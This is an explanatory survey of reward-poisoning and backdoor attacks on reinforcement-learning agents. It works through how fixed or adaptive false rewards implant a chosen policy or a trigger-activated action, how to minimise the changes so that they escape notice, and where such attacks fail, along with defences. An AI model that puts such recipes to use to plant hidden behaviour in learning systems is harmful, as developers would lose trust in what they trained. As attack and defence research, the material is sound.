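# Static and dynamic reward poisoning in reinforcement learning: when corrupted rewards can implant a chosen policy

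## Rewards, policies and the ways an attacker can corrupt them

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or the learner, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually favours the actions that bring in more reward over time. In reward poisoning, an attacker alters the rewards during training so that the agent learns behaviour the attacker has chosen. Some attackers need access to the machine on which the agent trains, but many systems take their rewards from user feedback, which an attacker can fake without breaking in. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a seller on a shopping platform who posts fake purchases and reviews so that the ranking system promotes the seller's product.

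Much of the research concerns an attacker's choice between setting the false rewards once, before training starts, and adjusting them as the agent learns. Fixed rewards are simpler and require less knowledge of the learner. Whether they are enough depends on the environment, the behaviour the attacker wants, and the limits on the attacker.

### A two-state example

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the usual notation.

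Suppose a farm robot is either at the depot or in the field, and at each step it can stay or move to the other place. Staying at the depot earns 1, staying in the field earns 2, and moving earns 0. The robot's return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a robot that stays in the field forever has a return of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A robot that stays at the depot forever has a return of 10.

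The value V of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The best achievable action values, Q\*, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over chance. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available next. For the robot, the equation has this solution:

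| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | stay | 1 | Depot | 17.2 |
| Depot | move | 0 | Field | 18 |
| Field | stay | 2 | Field | 20 |
| Field | move | 0 | Depot | 16.2 |

Staying at the depot gives a reward of 1 and leaving gives 0, but leaving is the better action because it leads to the field. If the discount factor γ is below 0.5, the robot should stay instead. This complicates reward poisoning. The attacker changes immediate rewards, but the agent chooses actions by their long-run value, so an action's later consequences can outweigh the reward the attacker set for it.

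An agent usually starts without knowing the rewards or the transition probabilities, so it estimates Q from experience. Q-learning, a common method, keeps a table of estimates. After each step, it moves the entry for (s, a) part of the way toward r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward it just received. These rewards are the agent's only evidence of what its task is. If an attacker changes them, the update rule can't detect the change, and the agent learns to maximize the corrupted rewards instead of the true ones.

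### Target policies and backdoors

An attacker may aim to install a whole policy, the target policy π†. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies a strict version, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change to the reward function that makes π† better than every other deterministic policy by a chosen margin. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also allows a partial version, in which the attacker names some target states and the acceptable actions in each, and does not care what the agent does elsewhere.

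Suppose a rival wants the robot never to leave the depot. The rival can raise the reward for staying there by anything over 0.8, since staying forever then returns more than 18. The rival can instead penalize the robot for leaving, but the penalty has to exceed 8. It must be ten times larger than the increase in reward because the robot receives that increase at every step but incurs the penalty only once, when it leaves.

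The other aim is a backdoor. The agent behaves normally until a planted signal, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it takes a target action a⁺ whatever the consequences. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) introduced such attacks for agents that learn with neural networks. Its trigger was a 3×3-pixel patch in the corner of an Atari game screen. When the attacker inserted the patch during training, they set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise.

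*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) measures both parts of this aim. Attack success is the probability that the trained agent takes a⁺ when the trigger is present, averaged over states. Stealth is measured by the difference in value between the poisoned agent's policy and a cleanly trained agent's policy, both in the original environment without the trigger. The attacker wants this difference to be small. The poisoning rate β is the share of training steps at which the attacker inserts the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues' attack worked with 20,000 triggered states out of 80 million, a rate of 0.025%. Raising β tends to increase attack success, but it can also hurt the agent's performance on its real task (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*).

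This notion of stealth covers only how well the finished agent performs. An attack can satisfy it perfectly while filling the training log with rewards that anyone who looked would find absurd.

A backdoor amounts to a target policy on an enlarged environment, in which every state has a second copy that carries the trigger. The attacker wants the agent to choose a⁺ in the copies and the ordinary optimal action in the originals. Theorems about target policies are therefore relevant to backdoors, although the backdoor attacker typically has access to fewer rewards. The definitions of success and stealth are also used outside reward poisoning. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a backdoor that a rigged simulator installs without changing the rewards.

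### Constant, fixed-table and dynamic false rewards

For the theory, what matters most is what the false reward may depend on.

Constant poisoning uses a single number c, which does not depend on the agent's current state or the state the action leads to. In every poisoned state, the attacker replaces the reward with +c for the wanted action and −c for any other. Kiourti and colleagues used rewards of ±1, which is the case c = 1.

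In fixed-table poisoning, the attacker fills in a table of rewards before training and never revises it. The rewards can depend on the state and action, and sometimes on the next state. The robot's rival used such a table, with a penalty of a little over 8 for leaving the depot and true rewards everywhere else.

In dynamic poisoning, the false reward can also depend on the learner's current policy, value estimates or history. In Rathbun and colleagues' scheme, the reward in a triggered state is 1 for the target action and 0 otherwise, minus γ times the value of the next state under the agent's current policy. If the trigger is at the depot and the target action is "stay", the false reward for leaving varies with the robot's current policy, so a fixed table cannot represent it. When that policy is to remain in the field after reaching it, the field is worth 20 and leaving the depot brings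 a false reward of −0.9 × 20 = −18. When the policy is to head straight back and stay at the depot, the field is worth only 9 and the same step brings −0.9 × 9 = −8.1.

The published terms do not match these classes exactly. Rathbun and colleagues call poisoning "static" when the attacker sets the reward to pre-determined, fixed values. That definition seems to cover any fixed table, but the formula behind their proofs allows only +c and −c. Zhang and colleagues call an attack "non-adaptive" when the change to the reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state, which includes every fixed table. Rakhsha and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they describe earlier attacks as functions of state and action, independent of the learning process. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) still uses the terms "adaptive" and "non-adaptive".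 It compares the two kinds of attacker in bandits, environments with a single state, and finds that adaptive attackers harm the learner more.

Results about "static" rewards and "non-adaptive" rewards are therefore not interchangeable. A constant is a special case of a fixed table, and a fixed table is a special case of a dynamic rule, one that does not depend on the learner. Under equal restrictions, if an attack succeeds with a constant, then some table and some dynamic rule also succeed. A proof that every dynamic rule fails also rules out tables and constants. Neither implication holds in reverse. Rathbun and colleagues prove that static poisoning fails in certain environments, but their proof applies only to constants, and a table that varies by state may still work there.

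### Four restrictions on the attacker

Two papers can reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of attack because they restrict the attacker differently. Four restrictions account for most of these disagreements.

Attacks differ in which rewards the attacker may change. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the attacker may change the reward at any step. Backdoor attackers are more restricted. In the inception paper, Rathbun and colleagues require the attacker to leave the reward unchanged on any step between two untriggered states. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) base the restriction on the agent's actions instead, and let the attacker alter a reward only when the agent has departed from the target policy.

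Another constraint is the size of a single change, which Zhang and colleagues cap at Δ. The Δ an attacker needs depends on how many rewards it can change. The robot's rival needed a bonus of 0.8 or a penalty of 8 when changing one entry of the table. If the rival combines a bonus for staying at the depot, a penalty for leaving it and a lower reward in the field, each change need only be just over 0.4.

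Another restriction, separate from any cap on Δ, keeps false rewards between the lowest and highest true rewards. Rathbun and colleagues argue for it because many training programs clip or rescale rewards to a fixed interval, which can erase an outsized false reward, and a simple check would detect out-of-range values anyway. The robot's true rewards run from 0 to 2, so a bonus that lifts the depot's reward from 1 to 1.81 is allowed, while a fine that pushes a reward below −8 is not, however large Δ may be. Kiourti and colleagues treat their false rewards of ±1 as in range because they normalise rewards to the interval from −1 to 1. Rathbun and colleagues nevertheless count that attack among those that ignore the restriction, because they give the range of true rewards in standard Atari benchmarks as 0 to 1, which excludes −1.

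The restrictions also interact. Suppose the rival must keep rewards within the allowed range and cannot change the reward for staying at the depot. Leaving already earns 0, the lowest value allowed, so the rival cannot penalize it further. The rival can still succeed by cutting the field's reward from 2 to 1.1, which makes the trip not worth taking. If the rival cannot change the field's rewards either, the attack is impossible.

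The last measure, used in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026), is the sum of the absolute sizes of all reward changes during training. The paper calls an environment attackable, for a given target policy, if an attacker can make the agent follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes while this sum grows more slowly than training time. If the sum must grow in proportion to training time, the environment is intrinsically robust.

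On this measure the bonus is larger than the fine. The rival adds the bonus of 0.8 at every step the robot spends at the depot, which comes to about 800,000 over a million steps. The fine of 8 applies only when the robot leaves, which a competent learner does less and less often. Rangi and colleagues give this as the reason for leaving the target action's reward unchanged.

"Attack cost" has other meanings in the literature. Zhang and colleagues count the steps on which the agent's Q-table does not yet favour the target policy, so an attack with a low cost by their measure works quickly but may change rewards by very large amounts. Rakhsha and colleagues average the reward changes together with a penalty for each step on which the agent departs from the target policy.

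### What each kind of result can settle

A proof by construction shows that an attack exists under the stated assumptions by describing one and proving that it works. Those assumptions can favor the attacker. For instance, the proofs by Rathbun and colleagues use the exact value of the agent's current policy, but their working attack has to estimate it from completed episodes.

Rangi and colleagues prove that if false rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the target action's reward must stay true, there is at least one environment and target policy for which no attack on rewards alone can succeed. This counterexample shows that such attacks don't work in every environment, but it doesn't establish how common the exceptions are. Their summary table shortens the result to "Infeasible", which could be misread as meaning that a bounded range protects every environment. For example, if the rival's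 target policy is for the robot to return to the depot and stay there, setting the field's reward to 0 installs that policy while keeping every reward in range and leaving the target actions' rewards unchanged.

Threshold theorems apply to a whole class of environments. Zhang and colleagues give sizes of Δ below which every attack on a Q-learning agent fails, and a larger size above which they can construct one that succeeds. Their theorems don't determine whether attacks can succeed at sizes in between, but in their experiments some attacks worked below the size that guarantees success. For linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a set of features, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a condition on total cost that is both necessary and sufficient for an attack to succeed.

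Experiments show how learning algorithms respond to corrupted rewards in practice. They are needed because many of the proofs rely on assumptions that agents built on neural networks do not meet, such as a finite table of values and endless visits to every state. However, experiments cannot show that an environment is safe, since an attack that fails in a trial may have had the wrong settings.

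## Proofs by construction: fixed reward tables that make any policy optimal

An attacker who can overwrite the reward in every state can use constant poisoning, with any positive c, to install any target policy π† that names one action for each state. No reward exceeds c, so no policy can return more than c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), and π† returns exactly this much from every state. An agent that considers deviating once and then going back to π† compares these action values:

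Q′(s, π†(s)) = c + γ · c/(1 − γ)

Q′(s, a) = −c + γ · c/(1 − γ), for any other action a

The deviation loses 2c immediately and gains nothing later, because every next state is worth the same c/(1 − γ). This holds for every γ below 1 and any transition probabilities, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the environment works or what its true rewards are.

Zhang and Parkes (2008) state an early form of this result in a footnote to *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*. They give the same positive reward to every action that matches the policy and zero to every other action. This works as well as ±c because, in a task that never ends, adding the same number to every reward shifts all returns equally. For the same reason, the method still works when rewards are limited to a fixed range. The farm robot's rival can give 2 for each wanted action and 0 for each unwanted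 one, the highest and lowest of the true rewards.

The proof needs every next state to have the same value. If some states keep their true rewards, a deviation can lead to a better state than π† does. The end of an episode causes the same problem because it acts as a state with value 0 that the attacker has not overwritten. The attack can also require large changes to the rewards, because it usually alters those for wanted actions, as the rival's bonus did. So fixed rewards are enough to install any policy when the attacker can change the rewards in every state by any amount.

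### Choosing the action values first

Many other tables also work. To find them, the attacker can choose the action values first and then calculate the rewards that produce them. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, prove that for given transition probabilities and a given γ below 1, each reward table has exactly one table of optimal action values, and each table of action values comes from exactly one reward table. The first half holds because each application of the Bellman equation shrinks the largest difference between two candidate Q-tables by at least a factor of γ, so the equation can have only one solution. The second half is a rearrangement of the same equation:

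R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ · E[ max over a′ of Q′(s′, a′) ]

The attacker chooses any Q′ in which the target action has the highest value in each state, and the formula gives the rewards that make Q′ correct. Ma and colleagues use the simplest choice, a value of ε for every target action and 0 for every other action. The resulting rewards are (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the others. These differ by ε, so if ε = 2c this is the constant attack with the same number added to every reward.

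Suppose the rival wants the farm robot to stay at the depot, and to return there whenever it is in the field. With γ = 0.9, here are two possible choices of Q′ and the rewards they lead to:

| State | Action | True reward | Q′, choice A | R′, choice A | Q′, choice B | R′, choice B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | stay (target) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Depot | move | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
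| Field | move (target) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Field | stay | 2 | 9 | 0 | 8.5 | 0.4 |

In choice A, the best action in either state has a value of 10, so the formula subtracts 0.9 × 10 = 9 from every entry. In choice B, the best action in the field has a value of 9, so the reward for staying there is 8.5 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.4. Choice B changes only one of the four rewards, compared with two in choice A, and the target action's value is still at least 0.5 higher than the other action's in each state.

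Unlike the constant attack, this recipe requires the transition probabilities, but it lets the attacker choose among all the tables that install π†. It works for any policy that has a single action in each state. A policy that picks at random between two actions can be optimal only if both have the same value, so no reward table can make it the only optimal policy. An attacker who can change every entry by any amount therefore doesn't need a false reward that follows the learner's progress. A cap on each change can rule these tables out, and the threshold theorems concern how large that cap must be.

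### Finding the cheapest table

Among the reward tables that make the target policy better than every other policy by a margin ε, an attacker who wants to avoid notice must find the one nearest to the true rewards. Without the margin, there would usually be no nearest table, because the attacker could always get slightly nearer to the true rewards by reducing the target policy's lead.

The answer depends on how the attacker measures distance. For the robot, let x be the increase in the reward for staying at the depot, y the increase in the reward for leaving the field, and z the cut in the reward for staying in the field. Under the target policy, the depot has value 10(1 + x) and the field has value y + 9(1 + x). If the target action's value must exceed the alternative's by 0.5, the requirement in the field simplifies to 0.9x + 0.1y + z ≥ 1.6. All three solutions below also meet the requirement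 at the depot without changing the reward for leaving it.

| What the attacker minimises | Depot, stay (true reward 1) | Field, move (true reward 0) | Field, stay (true reward 2) | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 1.79 | 0.09 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| Largest single change | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Minimising the sum of the changes concentrates the attack on one entry, while minimising the largest change spreads it over three. Spreading the attack would suit an attacker who expects someone to check individual rewards for outliers.

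Programs of this kind predate the research on attacks. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) study a problem they call policy teaching. An interested party, such as a teacher who hands out gold stars or a firm that offers discounts, adds incentives to an agent's own rewards. The party has a limited budget and cannot punish the agent. Zhang and Parkes find the smallest incentives that induce a single chosen policy by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

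Their incentives depend only on the state, so they cannot install some policies. Their example has two states and the actions "stay" and "move". Suppose the party wants the agent to stay in both states. Staying in the first state is best only if that state is worth at least as much as the second, and staying in the second is best only if the reverse is true. The states must therefore have equal value, which makes moving just as good as staying. Rewards that depend on the action as well as the state remove this problem, because a fixed table can then give two actions in the same state different rewards.

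The computation also becomes harder when the aim is less specific. Zhang and Parkes show that finding the most valuable policy the party can teach within its limit on reward changes is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, prove that it is also NP-hard to find, even approximately, the smallest reward change that keeps an agent within a set of acceptable policies. An attacker who would accept any of several behaviours can still pick one and compute a change that teaches it, but may alter the rewards more than necessary.

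### Attacks on recorded data and on live learners

Ma and colleagues turned the idea into an attack on a batch of recorded experience. The victim has a file of steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It estimates the transition probabilities and the average reward for each state-action pair from the file, then computes the best policy for this estimated environment. The attacker changes only the rewards in the file. If every state-action pair appears at least once, which the victim needs for its estimates, the attack is possible for every target policy. Finding the smallest change to the rewards that works is a convex program, so a standard solver finds the true minimum.

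They also bound the size of the smallest successful attack. Let D be the target action's largest shortfall against the best alternative in any state of the clean data, plus the margin. If size means the largest change to any single reward, the minimum is between ½(1 − γ)D and ½(1 + γ)D. For the robot, D is 20 − 16.2 + 0.5 = 4.3, so the bounds are about 0.2 and 4.1, and the actual minimum is 0.8. The bounds give an attacker a rough estimate, but they are loose when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.9, the upper bound is 19 times the lower one. If size means the sum of all changes, the upper bound also grows in proportion to the number of recorded steps.

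In a grid world, Ma and colleagues diverted an agent from its best route to a path the attacker chose. The reward changes had a Euclidean norm of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. In a second grid, they made the agent walk to a more distant goal with changes whose norm was 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. The changes tended to be larger near the starting point.

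The result depends on how the learner represents rewards. Ma and colleagues' other victim is a linear quadratic regulator, a controller that fits a quadratic formula to its losses and chooses actions as a linear function of the state. It cannot learn a nonlinear policy, whatever the rewards, and even some linear policies are not optimal for any loss it could fit. Ma and colleagues therefore chose a target that solves a control problem of the same type. They redirected a simulated vehicle by changing the rewards across 400 recorded steps. The changes had a total size of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards.

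In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) study agents that maximise average reward per step, without discounting. They assume that the environment is ergodic, which here means that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy. The farm robot's environment isn't ergodic, because a robot that always stays at the depot never reaches the field.

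The attacker studied by Rakhsha and colleagues has to make the target policy π† better than every other policy by at least ε. With 100 states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 other policies, far too many to check. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that if π† beats the 100 policies that differ from it in a single state by ε, it beats all the others by ε too. The attacker can therefore solve a convex program with a manageable number of linear conditions, and it always has a solution. Solving it for a 100-state environment took less than a second.

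If the attacker leaves the rewards for target actions alone, the cheapest table has an explicit formula. For an unwanted action a in state s, the attacker compares π† with the policy that takes a in s and otherwise follows π†. The attacker then cuts the reward for a by

χ(s, a) = (average reward of the deviating policy − average reward of π† + ε) / (share of time the deviating policy spends in s)

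or by nothing if this is negative. The division is there because the penalty affects the agent only when it is in s, so a rarely visited state needs a larger one. The sizes of these cuts give an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack overall. The lower limit is half the largest cut, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the possible next states overlap for different states and actions. In an environment without chance, this overlap is usually 0 and the lower limit is useless. The paper's test environment is a chain of four states in which each action fails 10% of the time and sends the agent to a random state. There the overlap is 0.1, so the lower limit is a twentieth of the largest cut.

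The same table works on an agent that is still learning. The attacker computes it once and supplies every reward from it. Rakhsha and colleagues consider learners with sublinear regret, meaning that their average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero over time. Under the false rewards, every policy other than π† is worse by at least ε, so the share of steps on which such a learner departs from π† also shrinks to zero. The attacker must know the environment's rewards and transition probabilities but doesn't need to know which learning algorithm the agent uses.

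In their simulations, the table closest to the true rewards required a large total change when used against a live learner, because it altered the rewards for target actions. The table that left target actions alone was further from the true rewards, but the average change it made per step fell towards zero. The computable test addresses the separate problem of whether the total change can stay low in environments that aren't ergodic.

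### Reward changes that never alter the policy

A reward table can also change a great deal and have no effect on the optimal policy. Designers often add extra rewards as hints to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. It can backfire: one agent that received bonuses for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect them forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

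F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run starting in s₀, these additions contribute

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The potential of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it doesn't depend on what the agent does. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, the argument requires γ below 1 and bounded potentials, so that the last term goes to zero. Every policy's return then shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

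The rival's fine for leaving the depot had to exceed 8 to keep the robot there, but a shaping table can contain a larger fine without changing which policy is best. If the depot's potential is 0 and the field's is −10, leaving the depot brings a fine of 9, each step of staying in the field brings a bonus of 1, and returning brings a bonus of 10. A robot that goes to the field for good loses 9 at once and recovers 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 later. A robot that goes straight back recovers 0.9 × 10 = 9 on its second step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps around a loop can still carry positive bonuses, as the return to the depot does here, but the agent can't raise its total by going around again.

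The recipe from action values gives the same result. If the attacker chooses Q′(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), the formula for R′ gives the true reward plus the expected value of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Shaping shifts all the action values in a state by the same amount, so their order stays the same, whereas an attack has to change which action ranks first. A potential that also depends on the action can change that order. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) notes that the agent must then add the potential back when it chooses an action, or it may choose the wrong one.

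Ma and colleagues ran the comparison on a small data set. Their environment has two states and gives a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving. The attacker wants the agent always to move. The attack sets the reward to 0 for staying and 1 for moving, which reverses the policy. Shaping with the optimal values as potentials sets the reward to 0 for staying and −1 for moving, and the agent still stays. Both tables change every reward by 1, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is an attack.

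Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from potential-based shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant, no change to transition rewards preserves the optimal policy in every environment. Other changes can still preserve it in a particular environment. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for staying at the depot isn't potential-based, but the robot still leaves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

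### The trace of a cheapest attack

A minimum-cost attack changes the rewards no more than necessary, so wherever the attacker had to suppress a better alternative, the target policy scores exactly ε higher than that alternative. Banihashem and colleagues base a defence on these gaps. The agent, which sees only the poisoned rewards, computes the best policy for them, π†. It then lists the policies that differ from π† in one state and score exactly ε lower, because the attacker may have suppressed them.

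They prove that the list limits what the true rewards could have been. For each policy on it, the attacker may have lowered the rewards for states and actions that this policy visits more often than π† does, and raised the rewards for those that π† visits more often. The agent knows the direction of each such change but not its size, so it cannot reconstruct the true rewards, and π† could be arbitrarily bad under them. But the agent can restrict itself to policies whose score would not fall if any of these changes were reversed, and choose the one that scores highest under the poisoned rewards. This policy is guaranteed to score at least as well under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. Since the agent can calculate the poisoned score, it knows a minimum for its true performance.

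Banihashem and colleagues demonstrate this on the four-state chain from the work on environment poisoning, with γ = 0.99 and an attack margin of 0.1. A policy's score is its return multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts the score on the same scale as a single reward.

| Policy | Score under true rewards | Score under poisoned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true rewards | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Attacker's target | −0.42 | 0.11 |
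| Defence | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The defence policy differs from the target in only one state, where it takes the opposite action 94% of the time. This recovers 0.45 of the 0.76 that the agent would have lost to the attack. The defence policy still falls well short of the best policy because the agent has to allow for every set of true rewards that fits the evidence.

Even with this guarantee, the defence can do worse than the target policy, π†. Banihashem and colleagues prove an upper bound on the agent's loss under a further condition, which holds, for example, when actions have little effect on which states the agent visits. If that condition fails, the defence can be worse than π† by an arbitrarily large amount for some true rewards consistent with the poisoned ones.

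The agent also has to guess ε. If it assumes a maximum below the attacker's real margin, it finds no suspicious gaps and adopts π†, so the defence gives no protection. An attacker who knows about the defence can exploit this by changing the rewards more to create a larger margin. If the agent assumes too high a maximum and nobody has tampered with the rewards, it may abandon an optimal policy. Random changes to the rewards after the attack also weaken the defence, because they blur the exact gaps the agent is looking for. Finally, the analysis assumes that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that implants π†. An attacker who writes +c and −c into every state isn't minimising the change, so the theorem about the true rewards doesn't apply.

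*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats choosing the defence's parameter as a repeated game against an adaptive attacker. Over T rounds, the defender's total loss exceeds the loss from always using the best parameter by an amount that grows roughly as √T, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero.

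## Counterexamples: environments in which constant rewards fail

Constant poisoning can install any policy when the attacker overwrites the reward in every state, but a backdoor attacker overwrites only the rewards in triggered states. A punished action can then still lead to more future reward than the target action.

Kiourti and colleagues inserted the trigger at regular intervals, whereas in Rathbun and colleagues' model it appears at each step with probability β, whatever the state. The agent receives +c or −c on triggered steps and the true reward on untriggered ones, and the trigger doesn't change where each action leads. *SleeperNets* gives two small environments in which this scheme fails. In M1, the agent ignores the trigger in one state, so the attack doesn't achieve attack success. In M2, the agent obeys the trigger but performs worse on its ordinary task, so the attack doesn't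 achieve stealth.

### M1: the target action ends the episode

M1 begins in a state called Start. The target action a⁺ ends the episode. The other action, a₁, leads to a state called Survive, where the agent stays forever whatever it does. Both actions in Start give a reward of 0. Each step in Survive gives a true reward of c, which Rathbun and colleagues set equal to the attacker's constant.

Suppose the trigger appears at Start. If the agent takes a⁺, it receives +c and the episode ends. If it takes a₁, it loses c immediately but then collects c at every later step. It gets this c from the true reward on untriggered steps and by taking a⁺ on triggered steps, which does no harm in Survive.

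Rathbun and colleagues value a₁ at −c + (c + γc + γ²c + …) = c/(1 − γ) − c, which is more than c when γ > 1/2. This sum counts the first reward in Survive at full value, although it arrives one step after the choice. With standard discounting, the two action values are

Q(a⁺) = c

Q(a₁) = −c + γc/(1 − γ)

and a₁ is better when γ > 2/3. In the inception paper, Rathbun and colleagues discount a very similar example in the standard way. The correction doesn't affect their conclusion, because the proof needs only one value of γ below 1 for which the attack fails. It does mean that the attack succeeds in M1 when γ is between 1/2 and 2/3.

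When the attack fails, it fails in only one of the two states where the agent acts. The agent still takes a⁺ when it sees the trigger in Survive, so attack success averaged over the two states is one half.

The counterexample doesn't depend on the true reward in Survive either. If untriggered steps there give no reward, the agent's only positive reward is the attacker's bonus, which it expects to collect on a share β of steps. The value of a₁ is then −c + βγc/(1 − γ), and a₁ is better when γ > 2/(2 + β). This condition doesn't depend on c, so a larger bonus doesn't help the attacker. The bonus rewards the agent for staying in the episode, which a⁺ would end.

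The same effect occurs without an attacker. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic environments for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate behaviour, includes a three-state environment in which the agent either alternates between two states until time runs out or moves to a terminal state early. An algorithm biased towards long episodes does well in the version where every reward is +1 and badly in the version where every reward is −1.

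### M2: bonuses make a slow route worthwhile

In M2, the agent at Start chooses between the target action a⁺, which leads to a fast route with two more steps, and a₁, which leads to a slow route with three. In later states, both actions have the same effect. Only the last step of each route gives a true reward, which is again c. Without an attack, the fast route is better because its return is γ²c, while the slow route's is γ³c.

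During a poisoned run, each step along a route has probability β of carrying the trigger, and the agent then takes a⁺ and receives c. An agent that sees no trigger at Start compares

Slow route: γβc + γ²βc + γ³c

Fast route: γβc + γ²c

The reward at the last step is c with or without the trigger, so β doesn't appear in the final term of either sum. The slow route is better when γ > 1 − β. The extra step delays the true reward but gives the agent another chance of a bonus.

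The harm in M2 is small, though, when measured as a difference in value, as in the definition of stealth. An agent that takes the slow route loses a fraction 1 − γ of the true value of Start. The proof requires γ > 1 − β, so this fraction is less than β. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the agent would lose less than 0.5% of the value, which a developer watching its performance would probably not notice.

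A longer detour does more damage. Let R be the true reward at the end of either route, no longer tied to c, and let the slow route be k steps longer than the fast one. The slow route is then better when

γβc/(1 − γ) > (1 − β)R

The left side is the value of collecting bonuses forever, and the right side is the part of the final reward that the agent expects to earn from untriggered steps. The length k doesn't appear, so a constant that makes a one-step detour worthwhile also makes a hundred-step detour worthwhile. If the environment offers routes of several lengths, the agent prefers the longest. With γ = 0.99, an agent that takes a 100-step detour loses 63% of the true value of Start.

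A similar problem occurs in adversarial imitation learning, where the agent earns rewards for behaving like an expert. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes a "survival bias" in methods whose rewards are never negative. In a task that the agent should finish quickly, it can instead move in loops or take tiny steps near the expert's path, because each additional step earns more reward.

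### When a larger constant helps

An attacker whose constant is too small might simply raise it. Whether this works depends on what follows the two actions. Take any triggered state and compare the target action with a rival action, assuming that the agent takes the target action whenever it sees the trigger later. Let ΔG be the extra true reward that the rival action brings on later untriggered steps. Let ΔN be the extra number of later triggered steps that it brings. Both are expected totals, discounted back to the next step. The target action wins by 2c immediately and loses γ(ΔG + cΔN) afterwards, so it is the better choice only if

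c(2 − γΔN) > γΔG

Rathbun and colleagues don't state this condition, but it follows from their model. If γΔN is less than 2, a large enough c satisfies it. If γΔN is 2 or more and the rival action leads to at least as much true reward, no c satisfies it. If γΔN is more than 2 but the rival action leads to less true reward, only a small enough c satisfies it, so raising c can make the attack fail.

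M1 shows the first two cases. Suppose each untriggered step in Survive pays 1 and γ = 0.9. Then ΔN is 10β and ΔG is 10(1 − β), and the action values at Start when the trigger is present are:

| Constant c | Value of a⁺ | Value of a₁, β = 10% | Value of a₁, β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 23.3 |
| 100 | 100 | −1.9 | 176.3 |

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack works once c exceeds about 7.4. At 30%, increasing c makes the attack fail by a wider margin, because the agent expects to recover more in later bonuses than it loses by disobeying once. Increasing c stops helping when the poisoning rate β reaches 2/9, or about 22%. An attacker who responds to failure by inserting the trigger more often could make the attack impossible.

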